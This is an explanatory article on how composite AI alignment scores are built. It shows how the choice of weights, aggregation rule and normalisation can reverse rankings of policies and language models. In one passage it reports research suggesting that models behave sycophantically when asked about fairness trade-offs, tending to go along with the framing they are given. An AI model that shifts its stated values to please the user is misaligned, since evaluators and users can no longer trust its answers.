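# Combining welfare, harm and fairness into one alignment score: why rankings reverse and what the single number hides

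## What is a composite alignment score, and how is one built?

A composite alignment score is a single number for how well an AI system does on several values. An evaluator measures each value separately, such as how much good the system does, how much harm it avoids and how evenly it spreads the benefit, and then combines the results with a formula. Each value is called a *dimension*. The thing being scored is called a *policy*, which can be a model, an agent's decision rule or a way of deploying a system.

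The method is much older than its use on AI. International bodies have long used it to rank countries on competitiveness, innovation or human development. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. By then a review had found more than 160 such indices.

### An AI system that hands out scarce help

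Suppose an aid agency lets software decide which households get cash when there is not enough for all of them. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a similar real case, Togo's Novissi programme, which ranked households from mobile-phone data to reach the poorest 29%. In the rural evaluation, the programme missed 53% of the households it meant to reach. A formula that predicts poverty from a household's observable characteristics would have missed about 37%, but it needed a national social registry, which Togo did not have. Official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025. EU law classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits.

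In this case, welfare is how much better off the recipients are in total. Harm avoidance is how well the system avoids doing damage, such as cutting off a family that relies on the money. Fairness is how evenly the benefit reaches people.

One reason to score harm separately, rather than subtract it from the welfare total, is that the total can hide it. In a constructed example, *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) simulates two policies 200,000 times each. Their expected utilities were nearly equal, at 8.75 and 8.87, but the first policy broke a constraint in 7.8% of runs and the second in 2.0%.

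### From measurements to one number

The OECD handbook lays out ten steps, from defining the concept to drawing the charts. The number itself comes from choosing indicators, scoring them all in the same direction, putting them on a common scale, weighting them and aggregating them.

An indicator is what the evaluator counts, and it usually stands in for something harder to count. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity. A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make the request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful ones. But when Yu and colleagues multiplied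 the failure rates by how common such requests are in real conversations, they estimated that the model would produce hateful content more than six times as often as self-harm content.

Fairness must be defined before it can be measured, because equal shares and shares according to need can favor different households. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), an audit of how language models judge allocations, argues that users should be able to see a model's implicit fairness criterion before anyone uses the model for tasks such as benefits triage.

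The next step is to orient every measure so that a higher number means a better result. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports 1 minus the Gini coefficient as its fairness score. In this benchmark, a language model distributes tasks, which represent job opportunities, among twelve recipients of unequal ability. The benchmark has no separate harm measure, but it is a working example of an AI allocator evaluated with a composite score.

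Normalisation puts dollars, households and Gini points on a common scale. A common method, min–max, subtracts the lowest value from each result and divides by the range, so every result falls between 0 and 1. Another, the z-score, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Evaluators can also fix the ends of the scale in advance, as in the invented example below, where welfare runs from $500,000 to $1 million of benefit a month and harm from 0 to 100 wrongful cut-offs per 1,000 households.

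| Policy | Welfare: monthly benefit | Harm avoidance: wrongful cut-offs per 1,000 | Fairness: Gini coefficient | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900,000 → 0.8 | 60 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.57 |
| B | $700,000 → 0.4 | 20 → 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.63 |
| C | $600,000 → 0.2 | 30 → 0.7 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.50 |

The next step is to weight the dimensions. An evaluator can ask experts to divide a budget of points among them, poll the public, or derive weights statistically from the data. The OECD handbook describes weights as "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them, including the equal weights that most composite indicators use.

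The last operation is the aggregation rule, the formula that turns the dimension scores into the composite. With scores x₁, x₂, x₃ and weights w₁, w₂, w₃ that sum to 1, the common rules are:

- weighted arithmetic mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃
- weighted geometric mean: x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · x₃^w₃
- minimum: the lowest of x₁, x₂ and x₃

The formula gets most of the attention, perhaps more than it deserves. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a critical review, argues that the choices of what to measure and where to set thresholds should be as visible as any later step, because so much of the result depends on them.

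### Dominance and compensability

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. In the table, B dominates C. This is clear without a composite score, and a sensible aggregation rule should at least not rank C above B. A weighted arithmetic mean with positive weights always ranks the dominating policy higher. So does a geometric mean, as long as no dimension is at zero. The minimum can produce a tie, because it compares only the policies' worst scores. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) makes the equivalent point about the utilities of several decision-makers.

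Neither A nor B dominates the other. A produces $200,000 more benefit a month, while B wrongly cuts off fewer households and spreads the money more evenly. The composite score ranks them by setting an exchange rate between the measures. Under the plain average, 0.1 on the welfare scale is worth 0.1 on the harm scale, so an extra $50,000 a month makes up for wrongly cutting off ten more households in every thousand. That rate follows from the ends of the scales and the equal weights, so an agency can adopt it without ever having discussed it.

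A rule's *compensability* is how far it lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. Suppose policy A's harm avoidance score falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Under the arithmetic mean, a rise in welfare from 0.8 to 1.0 cancels the loss. Under an equally weighted geometric mean, another score must double to offset one that halves, so welfare would have to reach 1.6, which is off the scale. Under the minimum, no rise in welfare can offset the loss.

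A geometric mean still allows compensation, though evaluators sometimes write as if it did not. Shi and colleagues multiply fairness by efficiency (successful tasks divided by cost), which ranks policies the same way as an equally weighted geometric mean. They chose the product so that an allocator could not score high by maximising one objective at the complete expense of the other. Yet one of their comparison strategies, which gives tasks to the most efficient recipients, scored 31.2 with a fairness of only 0.25 and an efficiency of 122, beating all 20 language models in the test. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-V3, scored 30.1 with a fairness of 0.59. Efficiency has no upper limit on their scale, so a high enough value can offset a great deal of inequality.

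### Four published scores

AI evaluators have not settled on one rule for building a composite score. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* presented the Risk Index, which ranks leading models on hazardous behaviour. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades models against European human rights and democratic standards. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which measures how well a model's answers support a good human life. *EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026) proposes a framework for rating the ethical conduct of AI agents but has no empirical results yet.

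| Score | Dimensions | Weights | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Index, Center for AI Safety | Help with dual-use biology; weakness against jailbreaks; overconfidence; lying under pressure; strategic deception; harmful acts in text games | Equal (one sixth each) | Arithmetic mean, 0–100, lower is safer |
| Alignment Index, EuroSafeAI | Human rights; resistance to sociopolitical harm; historical accuracy; resistance to authoritarianism | Equal (one quarter each) | Arithmetic mean, 0–100 |
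| Flourishing AI Benchmark, Hilliard and colleagues | Character; relationships; happiness; meaning; health; finances; faith | Equal (one seventh each) | Geometric mean, 0–100; each dimension is itself a geometric mean of three component scores |
| EEFA, Pallikala and Hariprasad | Autonomy preservation; harm avoidance; transparency; privacy; accountability | 25%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 15% | Weighted arithmetic mean, 0–10 |

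None of these scores measures exactly welfare, harm avoidance and fairness, but the arithmetic works the same way. Under EEFA's weights, an agent with 0 out of 10 for harm avoidance and full marks elsewhere would get 7.5. In a real case from an early version of EuroSafeAI's leaderboard, GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 73, 96, 0 and 82 on the four dimensions. The mean of those scores is 63, which EuroSafeAI grades as "Fair", while their geometric mean is zero.

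Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area could not hide weakness in another. But the penalty for a low score is mild unless the score is close to zero. OpenAI's o3, which ranked first, scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on the other six areas. Its composite was 72, compared with 73 for a plain average of the seven scores.

Hilliard and colleagues deal with harm when they normalise the scores, before aggregating them. Free-text answers can score from −103 to 32.5 points on the rubric. They set every negative score to 0 and rescale the rest to 0–100. A harmful answer and a useless one therefore both get 0, and no aggregation rule can recover the difference.

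Missing data can matter as much as the formula. A later version of the EuroSafeAI leaderboard gives each model only three scores and averages them into an overall score. DeepSeek V4 Flash gets 71 there, which counts as "Good". On the same model's page in EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026), the score for historical accuracy is undefined, the composite reads "NaN" (not a number), and the rating is "Poor". This looks like a software fault rather than a judgement about the model, but a reader who saw only the certificate couldn't tell that from the grade.

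### Why evaluators want one number

People who have to pick a model want a ranking, and a table of separate results often does not provide one. *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis's announcement of 1 December 2026, gives this as a purpose of the firm's new Safety Index, which combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A single figure also makes progress easier to follow from year to year and results easier to report. Journalists and officials can repeat that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average on the Center for AI Safety index at launch, 33.6, without explaining six tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses an even more familiar format, giving AI companies school-style letter grades. Developers also use combined scores as rewards in training.

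Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to combine indicators into a single number. The OECD handbook describes two camps without endorsing either. One thinks a summary number can capture something real and attract attention that separate indicators do not. The other would stop at a good set of indicators because it finds the weighting arbitrary. One drawback the handbook lists is that a composite may disguise serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent.

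### Combining dimensions and combining people

A composite score combines several values, while a vote or an average of many people's ratings combines several people's judgments. The two problems share much of their mathematics and are easy to confuse, but either can arise without the other. A single evaluator still has to trade welfare against fairness, and a community that cares only about welfare still has to decide how much each person's welfare counts.

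The welfare score usually combines many people's welfare into one number before the composite is built. Researchers routinely average life satisfaction across a population, and *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) points out that this treats one point on the scale as the same amount of welfare for everybody. Fairness scores also depend on comparisons between people. If two recipients have one unit of aid each and the first gets a second unit, the fairness score, 1 minus the Gini coefficient, drops from 1 to 0.83. The new allocation therefore does not dominate the old one dimension by dimension, even though one person is better off and nobody is worse off.

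A single formula can combine both the dimensions of an outcome and the judgements of different people. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) first estimates how much weight each stakeholder puts on each feature of an outcome. These weights combine the features into one score for that person. It then rescales each person's set of weights to the same length, so that larger numbers don't give anyone more say, and averages the weights across people. Because each person's score is a weighted sum, the policy that does best under the averaged weights also has the highest average score across the stakeholders.

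A high average across people can include some who are badly off, just as a high average across dimensions can include a score of zero. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compared ways of fitting one model to the preferences of 2,387 people. Maximising total welfare harmed some of them, as did a standard method of training on human feedback. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose, mostly because meeting the guarantee for a few people greatly reduced welfare for everyone else.

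## Why can the same measurements put policies in a different order?

Two evaluators can agree on every measurement and still rank the policies differently if they average the scores in different ways. The next example uses three new invented policies for the aid agency, again labelled A, B and C, and weights the three dimensions equally.

| Policy | Welfare | Harm avoidance | Fairness | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
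|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.25 | **0.700** | 0.598 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.650 | **0.65** |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.667 | **0.654** | 0.50 |

Each rule ranks a different policy first. Policy A delivers the most benefit and does the least harm, but it spreads the money very unevenly. The arithmetic mean ranks it first, while the other two rules rank it last. None of the three policies dominates another, so the measurements alone do not determine the order.

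### One formula behind the three rules

The three rules are special cases of the weighted generalised mean, or power mean:

M_p = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + w₃x₃^p)^(1/p)

A weighted power mean raises each score to the power p, takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the results, and raises that mean to the power 1/p. With p = 1, this is the weighted arithmetic mean. It approaches the weighted geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum score as p goes to minus infinity. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, use this formula as a common framework for dozens of published indices, most of which use p = 1.

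A lower exponent gives low scores more influence, which reduces compensability. With an exponent of 1, a policy with perfect scores for welfare and harm avoidance and zero for fairness gets 0.67, which ties with C and beats B. It gets 0.44 with an exponent of 0.5, and 0 with an exponent of 0 or below. Economists express the same idea as an elasticity of substitution, which for this formula is 1/(1 − p). The minimum has an elasticity of 0 and the geometric mean has one of 1, while the arithmetic mean's is infinite.

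Lowering the exponent never raises a policy's composite score. B stays at 0.65 because its three scores are equal, while A and C eventually fall below it. A ranks first at exponents from 1 down to about 0.59, C from there down to about −0.33, and B at every lower exponent. An evaluator who wants "something between an average and a geometric mean" could therefore rank either A or C first.

In principle, people's choices can reveal which exponent fits their values. Someone who gives the dimensions equal weight and prefers C to A has an exponent below 0.59, if the formula describes their preferences. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, tried this kind of search on four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. They combined the losses of different groups of people rather than scores on different values, so higher exponents, rather than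 lower ones, give more weight to the worst result. An exponent of 1 adds up the weighted losses, and an exponent of infinity counts only the group that loses most.

The search took ten questions or fewer on average, but its result depended on the starting exponent. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models came out roughly utilitarian when the search began at 1 and tended to be more egalitarian when it began at infinity. An evaluator therefore can't simply ask a model which exponent to use. Becquey and colleagues suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what the user seems to want.

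### When the weights alone can change the order

Now keep the arithmetic mean and change only the weights. Let fairness have weight w and split the rest equally between welfare and harm avoidance. The composites are then:

- A: 0.925(1 − w) + 0.25w = 0.925 − 0.675w
- B: 0.65
- C: 0.65(1 − w) + 0.70w = 0.65 + 0.05w

A and C tie when 0.275 = 0.725w, where w is the weight on fairness. This gives a weight of about 0.38, with A winning below it and C above it. Equal weighting puts fairness at 0.33, so raising its weight by less than five percentage points changes the winner from A to C. Above 0.41, A also falls behind B.

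The fairness weight at which C overtakes A depends on the aggregation rule. Under the geometric mean it is about 0.27, so C already leads when the weights are equal. Under the arithmetic mean, B never wins if welfare and harm avoidance have the same weight, but it does win when welfare has a weight of 0.10 and harm avoidance and fairness have 0.45 each. B then scores 0.65, C 0.62 and A 0.61. Each policy can therefore come first under the arithmetic mean, depending on the weights.

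There is a limit to what weights can do. Positive weights can reverse the order of two policies only if neither dominates the other. To see why, subtract the second policy's score from the first's on each dimension, and call the differences d₁, d₂ and d₃. The gap between their arithmetic means is

G = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

If the first policy dominates, none of the differences is negative and at least one is positive. G is then positive for any positive weights, so the ranking cannot reverse.

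Conversely, if neither policy dominates and their scores are not identical, some positive weights favor the first policy and others favor the second. At least one difference between their scores is positive and at least one is negative. Putting nearly all the weight on a dimension where the first policy is better makes G positive, and putting nearly all of it on one where the second is better makes G negative. The same proof works for any other finite exponent if the scores are above zero, with the scores replaced by their powers or logarithms.

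Few people would defend putting nearly all the weight on one dimension, so it is more useful to test whether any reasonable weights reverse the order. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) use this idea in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* to build a partial ranking, in which one option ranks above another only if it scores higher under every set of weights in a chosen range.

Suppose the agency's staff disagree about the weights, but all accept that each dimension should get at least 0.30. Because G is a weighted sum, they only need to check the three extreme cases, in which one dimension has 0.40 and the others 0.30. A beats B in all three. C beats B in two and ties in the third. A beats C in two, but C beats A when fairness has 0.40. The staff can therefore agree to reject B, but the choice between A and C still depends on the weights they disagree about.

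When many options are compared on several dimensions, very little of the ranking may stay the same as the weights change. Decancq and Lugo describe a 1987 study by Becker and colleagues of the quality of life in 329 US metropolitan areas, using measures of climate, health, security and economic performance. Depending on the weights, 134 areas could come first and 150 could come last, including 59 that could do either.

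### Weights are exchange rates

The aggregation rule and the weights together set the exchange rate between two dimensions. Under the arithmetic mean, a small loss δ of fairness lowers the composite by w_F·δ. To restore it, welfare must rise by

(w_F / w_W) · δ

The rate is the ratio of the weights, and it is the same for every policy.

For the geometric mean, take logarithms. The composite's logarithm is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, so a small loss δ of fairness lowers it by w_F·δ/x_F. Welfare must now rise by

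(w_F / w_W) · (x_W / x_F) · δ

The rate depends on the policy's current scores, and the lower its fairness score, the more welfare it takes to offset a further loss of fairness. For any other exponent p, the middle term becomes (x_W / x_F)^(1 − p).

On the scales used earlier, 0.01 of welfare is $5,000 a month in benefits, so these rates can be expressed in money. With equal weights and the arithmetic mean, an extra $5,000 a month offsets a rise of 0.01 in the Gini coefficient under any policy. With the geometric mean, offsetting the same rise takes about $19,000 a month under policy A, where welfare is 0.95 and fairness only 0.25, and about $5,700 under policy C. An official who finds one of these amounts absurd has a reason to reject the rule, or at least the weights, even without a view on exponents.

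Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, argue that the weights in an arithmetic mean cannot express importance. The weights are exchange rates between units, so they depend on the units used, whereas the importance of fairness does not. Giving fairness twice the weight therefore does not make it twice as important, although that is what the phrase means in everyday speech.

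In one example of a sustainability index, €100 million of extra GDP makes up for losing one percentage point of protected species. If the statistician switches to GDP per person, the same trade-off might be €100 per person, so the weight must change even though nobody has changed their mind about how much nature matters.

Normalising does not solve the problem. Suppose the statistician divides each figure by that of the leading country. In the example, €100 million is 0.1% of the highest GDP, while €100 per person is 0.31% of the highest GDP per person. Keeping the same trade-off therefore requires a different ratio of weights. (Leaving the weights alone while the scale changes can reverse a ranking, which the next section takes up.)

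Munda and Nardo conclude that the only consistent way to set weights for an arithmetic mean is to ask directly how much of one dimension is worth giving up for another. Three dimensions need two such judgements. Suppose the agency would give up $100,000 a month in benefits to prevent ten wrongful cut-offs per 1,000 households, and $50,000 to lower the Gini coefficient by 0.1. On the scales above, 0.2 of welfare is then worth 0.1 of harm avoidance, and 0.1 of welfare is worth 0.1 of fairness. Harm avoidance must therefore have twice the weight of each of the others, so the weights are 0.25 for welfare, 0.50 for harm avoidance and 0.25 for fairness. With these weights, policy A scores 0.75, B 0.65 and C 0.625.

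This is much harder than assigning points for importance, and Munda and Nardo think that is probably why so few index builders do it. It also requires scores without uncertainty, which AI evaluations rarely have.

Munda and Nardo recommend a different kind of rule for evaluators who do want weights to express importance. This Condorcet-type rule, named after an 18th-century voting theorist, compares policies in pairs and adds up the weights of the dimensions on which each one is better. With equal weights, A beats both B and C in the example because it is better on welfare and harm avoidance. C beats B because it is better on welfare and fairness, so the ranking is A, C, B.

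Specialists call this rule non-compensatory because a win on one dimension, however large, cannot cancel a loss on another. The rule does not protect against very low scores, since the size of a loss doesn't count. A would still win if its fairness were 0.01. Munda and Nardo acknowledge that the approach may lose information about the strength of preferences. Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Decancq and Lugo describe one remedy, which is to score every possible order of the options and choose the one with the highest total.

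### What the Human Development Index pays for a year of life

The best-known dispute about exchange rates concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme uses to rank countries. The index combines scores for life expectancy, education and income per person. It was the arithmetic mean of the three scores before 2010 and has been their geometric mean since, as *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) explains.

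The aim was to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes. The index in the programme's 2005 report used the old formula, which let gains in areas such as income compensate for losses in life expectancy. Yet Decancq and Lugo quote the same report as saying that such gains could not do so.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would keep a country's HDI constant under the new formula if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, $5.51 in Liberia, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that cut life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have raised the country's HDI.

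The old index also placed a higher dollar value on an extra year of life expectancy in rich countries, because it measured income on a logarithmic scale. Decancq and Lugo put that value at nearly $7,000 in Belgium and $300 in Côte d'Ivoire in the old index. But the switch to a geometric mean lowered it in all but eight of 169 countries.

A change meant to limit substitution had this effect because the two means value a year of life differently. In the formulas above, with income on a logarithmic scale, the arithmetic mean values a year of life at a constant times income. The geometric mean multiplies that value by the income score divided by the life expectancy score. In a very poor country the income score is close to zero, so the geometric mean gives a year of life almost no value.

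The geometric mean is most sensitive to the lowest score, which in Zimbabwe was income. An evaluator who chooses it to protect people from harm could therefore end up giving more weight to a different score. In policy A, the lowest score is fairness. With equal weights, a 0.01 improvement in the Gini coefficient offsets one extra wrongful cut-off per 1,000 households under the arithmetic mean, but about 3.6 under the geometric mean.

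Rodríguez (2010) defended the index in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, writing as head of research at the office that produces it. He argued that Ravallion had asked the wrong question because the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, rather than welfare. On this view, the large differences in trade-offs show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries, and they are not estimates of the value of a life. He also thought the new formula had little practical effect. Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

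Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez could not dismiss trade-offs while objecting to perfect substitution, because that objection is itself about trade-offs. This seems right, whatever the index is supposed to measure. If the HDI rises when lives get shorter and incomes rise slightly, it implies that capabilities have increased, and readers can reasonably ask whether that is plausible.

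Ravallion still wanted to limit substitution. In the paper that started the exchange, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), he proposed a different formula that does so while avoiding most of the odd valuations. But in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (2017), Zambrano found that the family of indices Ravallion favored has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings. Zambrano traced each fault to particular assumptions and showed how to build an index without them. Someone who checked only the rankings or only the trade-offs would have missed one of the two faults.

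### Re-ranking twenty language models

The same thing happens with real AI systems. For the Social Welfare Function benchmark, Shi and colleagues publish fairness, efficiency and combined scores for 20 models from 2025, so anyone can combine fairness and efficiency in other ways.

The published scores do not equal the published fairness figures multiplied by the published efficiency figures. Claude Sonnet 4 has a fairness of 0.490 and an efficiency of 68.93, which multiply to 33.8, but its score is 27.98. Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have multiplied the two figures within each of the 63 test cases and then averaged the results, which gives a lower score if fairness tends to be low where efficiency is high. Multiplying the published figures instead moves Claude Sonnet 4 from fifth place to first.

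The table below shows the ten models with the most instructive changes. The arithmetic mean and the minimum use efficiency divided by 69.46, the highest value among the 20 models, to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. A different scale could change those two columns but not the product.

| Model | Fairness | Efficiency | Published rank | Rank by product | Rank by arithmetic mean | Rank by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
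| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.531 | 59.38 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.547 | 46.28 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max-preview | 0.572 | 49.18 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
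| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.438 | 61.27 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS is the most efficient allocator but one of the less fair ones. It ranks second by the arithmetic mean and fifteenth by the minimum. Claude Opus 4 rises from fifteenth by the mean to fourth by the minimum. On this scale, every model except Grok 4 has fairness as its lowest score, so ranking by the minimum is close to ranking by fairness alone.

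GPT-5 High stays at the bottom because 18 of the other 19 models dominate it. Only Grok 4, which is fairer but less efficient, could fall below it. The five models that lead the published ranking are the only undominated ones. No generalised mean with positive weights can put any of the other 15 alone in first place. The benchmark therefore provides much stronger evidence for its top group than for the order within it.

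Under a weighted arithmetic mean on the scale above, the top-ranked model changes at two critical weights for fairness. Hunyuan-TurboS ranks first below about 0.15, Claude Sonnet 4 between about 0.15 and 0.68, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, above about 0.68.

DeepSeek-V3-0324, the published winner, comes first only for weights between 0.675 and 0.678, a range so narrow that it might disappear if the published figures were not rounded. DeepSeek-V3.1, the published runner-up, cannot come first at any weight. The midpoint between Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 has a fairness of 0.542 and an efficiency of 61.4, both higher than DeepSeek-V3.1's. At any weight, at least one of those two models scores as high as their midpoint and therefore beats DeepSeek-V3.1. A weighted arithmetic mean can thus keep a balanced policy from ever ranking first, even though no single rival dominates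 it.

The product can also score unhelpful policies highly. Shi and colleagues included a strategy that gives each task to a recipient at random. It was less efficient than all 20 language models, but its fairness of 0.817 raised its score to 27.63, which would have put it sixth, ahead of 15 of the models.

The choice of rule also affects whether an intervention seems to work. Shi and colleagues added a promise to reward equitable distributions to the models' instructions. Hunyuan-TurboS's fairness then rose from 0.449 to 0.624, while its efficiency fell from 69.45 to 48.21. Its published score barely changed, from 28.1 to 27.6. On the same scale as before, the arithmetic mean fell from 0.72 to 0.66, but the minimum rose from 0.45 to 0.62.

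## How can rescaling, or adding one more policy, reverse the order of the others?

In the examples so far, only the weights or the formula changed. The policies' scores can change too, because many normalisation methods base their scale on the policies being compared. Min–max, which *Ratings and rankings* (2011) describes as the most common approach, usually gives 0 to the lowest result among them and 1 to the highest. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* scales results this way in a demonstration with ten fictitious countries.

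Suppose three policies, P, Q and R, have raw scores for welfare and fairness, which count equally. A fourth policy, S, then joins the comparison.

| Policy | Raw welfare, fairness | Normalised without S | Mean without S | Normalised with S | Mean with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 4 | 1.00, 0.571 | 0.786 | 1.00, 0.286 | **0.643** |
| Q | 6, 7 | 0.60, 1.00 | **0.800** | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.550 |
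| R | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| S | 0, 14 | – | – | 0, 1.00 | 0.500 |

P overtakes Q although neither has changed and S does not win. S doubles the range of the fairness scores from 7 to 14, which halves the value of Q's three-point lead on fairness. P's four-point lead on welfare is worth as much as before. If F is the range of the fairness scores, P's composite minus Q's is

½ (4/10 − 3/F)

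This is zero when the fairness range, F, is 7.5. Adding any new policy that increases F beyond 7.5 without changing the welfare range therefore puts P ahead.

An added policy can reverse the order of the others even if it is no better than any of them on any criterion. If fairness scores can be negative, a policy with 0 for welfare and −1 for fairness is dominated by P, Q and R, but it stretches the range to 8, which puts P ahead by 0.813 to 0.800. *PEJWAK* (2026), which proposes a new way of ranking options on several criteria, includes a test in which an added option that was worse than all the others on all five criteria still reversed the order of some of them. Moving the ends of a scale does not always cause a reversal. When options were removed one at a time in the same test, every removal moved at least one end, but five of them caused no reversals.

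Z-scores can also reverse the order. With the same numbers, Q narrowly leads P until S is added, and then P leads. Under min–max scaling, if only P and Q are left, each gets 1 on its better dimension and 0 on the other, so they tie at 0.5. Any two policies that each win one of two equally weighted dimensions would tie in the same way, even if one wins its dimension by a much larger raw margin.

The obvious remedy is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, and *PEJWAK* proves that its scores then no longer depend on which other options are present. Fixed ends also allow comparisons over time. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, notes that the usual normalisations prevent such comparisons because their reference points move as new data arrive, but he adds that the choice of fixed points is always partly arbitrary. If the evaluator fixes fairness at 0 to 14, P beats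 Q whether or not anyone tests S. If the scale runs from 0 to 7 and scores can exceed 1, Q beats P, and S beats both with a composite of 1.0. The evaluator therefore still needs a reason to choose 7 or 14.

### Changing the units

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents software that infers from people's choices how much weight they give to different values. It illustrates the model with a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability. A route through the city takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 units of fuel, while a highway route takes 2.1 and 1.2. Time and fuel count as negative scores.

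The driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability, so the composite is twice the efficiency score plus the sustainability score. The city route gets −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so the highway wins even though it is slower. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that results like this depend on the units of measurement. If the unit of time is half as long, the same trips take 3.6 and 4.2 units, and the city route wins by −9.2 to −9.6, even though the driver still considers efficiency twice as important.

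A geometric mean avoids this problem. Welsch gives an example with Dutch pollution figures from 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255, which suggests that pollution fell. But scientists can also express the phosphorus as an equivalent amount of nitrogen, which is ten times as large. The arithmetic mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls by 1.8% whichever way the phosphorus is expressed.

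Changing a dimension's units multiplies its values by a constant a. In an arithmetic mean, this has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the dimension's weight by a. In a geometric mean, it multiplies every policy's composite by a^w, where w is the dimension's weight, so the order stays the same.

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which formulas preserve rankings under which changes of scale, and Welsch summarises the results. Weights in kilograms are on a *ratio scale*, where the unit is arbitrary but zero means none. Temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit are on an *interval scale*, where the zero is arbitrary too. If every dimension is on a ratio scale with its own unit, the geometric mean gives the same ranking in any units. The arithmetic mean gives a stable ranking only if the dimensions share a unit, although their zeros may differ.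 If both the unit and the zero of every dimension are arbitrary, the only stable rankings are those based on a single dimension.

An evaluator can lose the protection of the geometric mean without noticing. The number of wrongful cut-offs has a true zero, but the harm avoidance score used earlier subtracts that number, per 1,000 households, from a ceiling of 100 and divides the result by the ceiling, so the evaluator's choice of ceiling sets the score's zero. Policies A, B and C from the previous section wrongly cut off 10, 35 and 50 households per 1,000. With a ceiling of 100, the geometric mean ranks C first with 0.654, then B with 0.650 and A with 0.598. With a ceiling of 60, the order reverses: A gets 0.583, B 0.560 and C 0.454. Min–max normalisation can also reverse the order, because it moves the zero to the lowest score in the comparison.

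### Is rank reversal an error?

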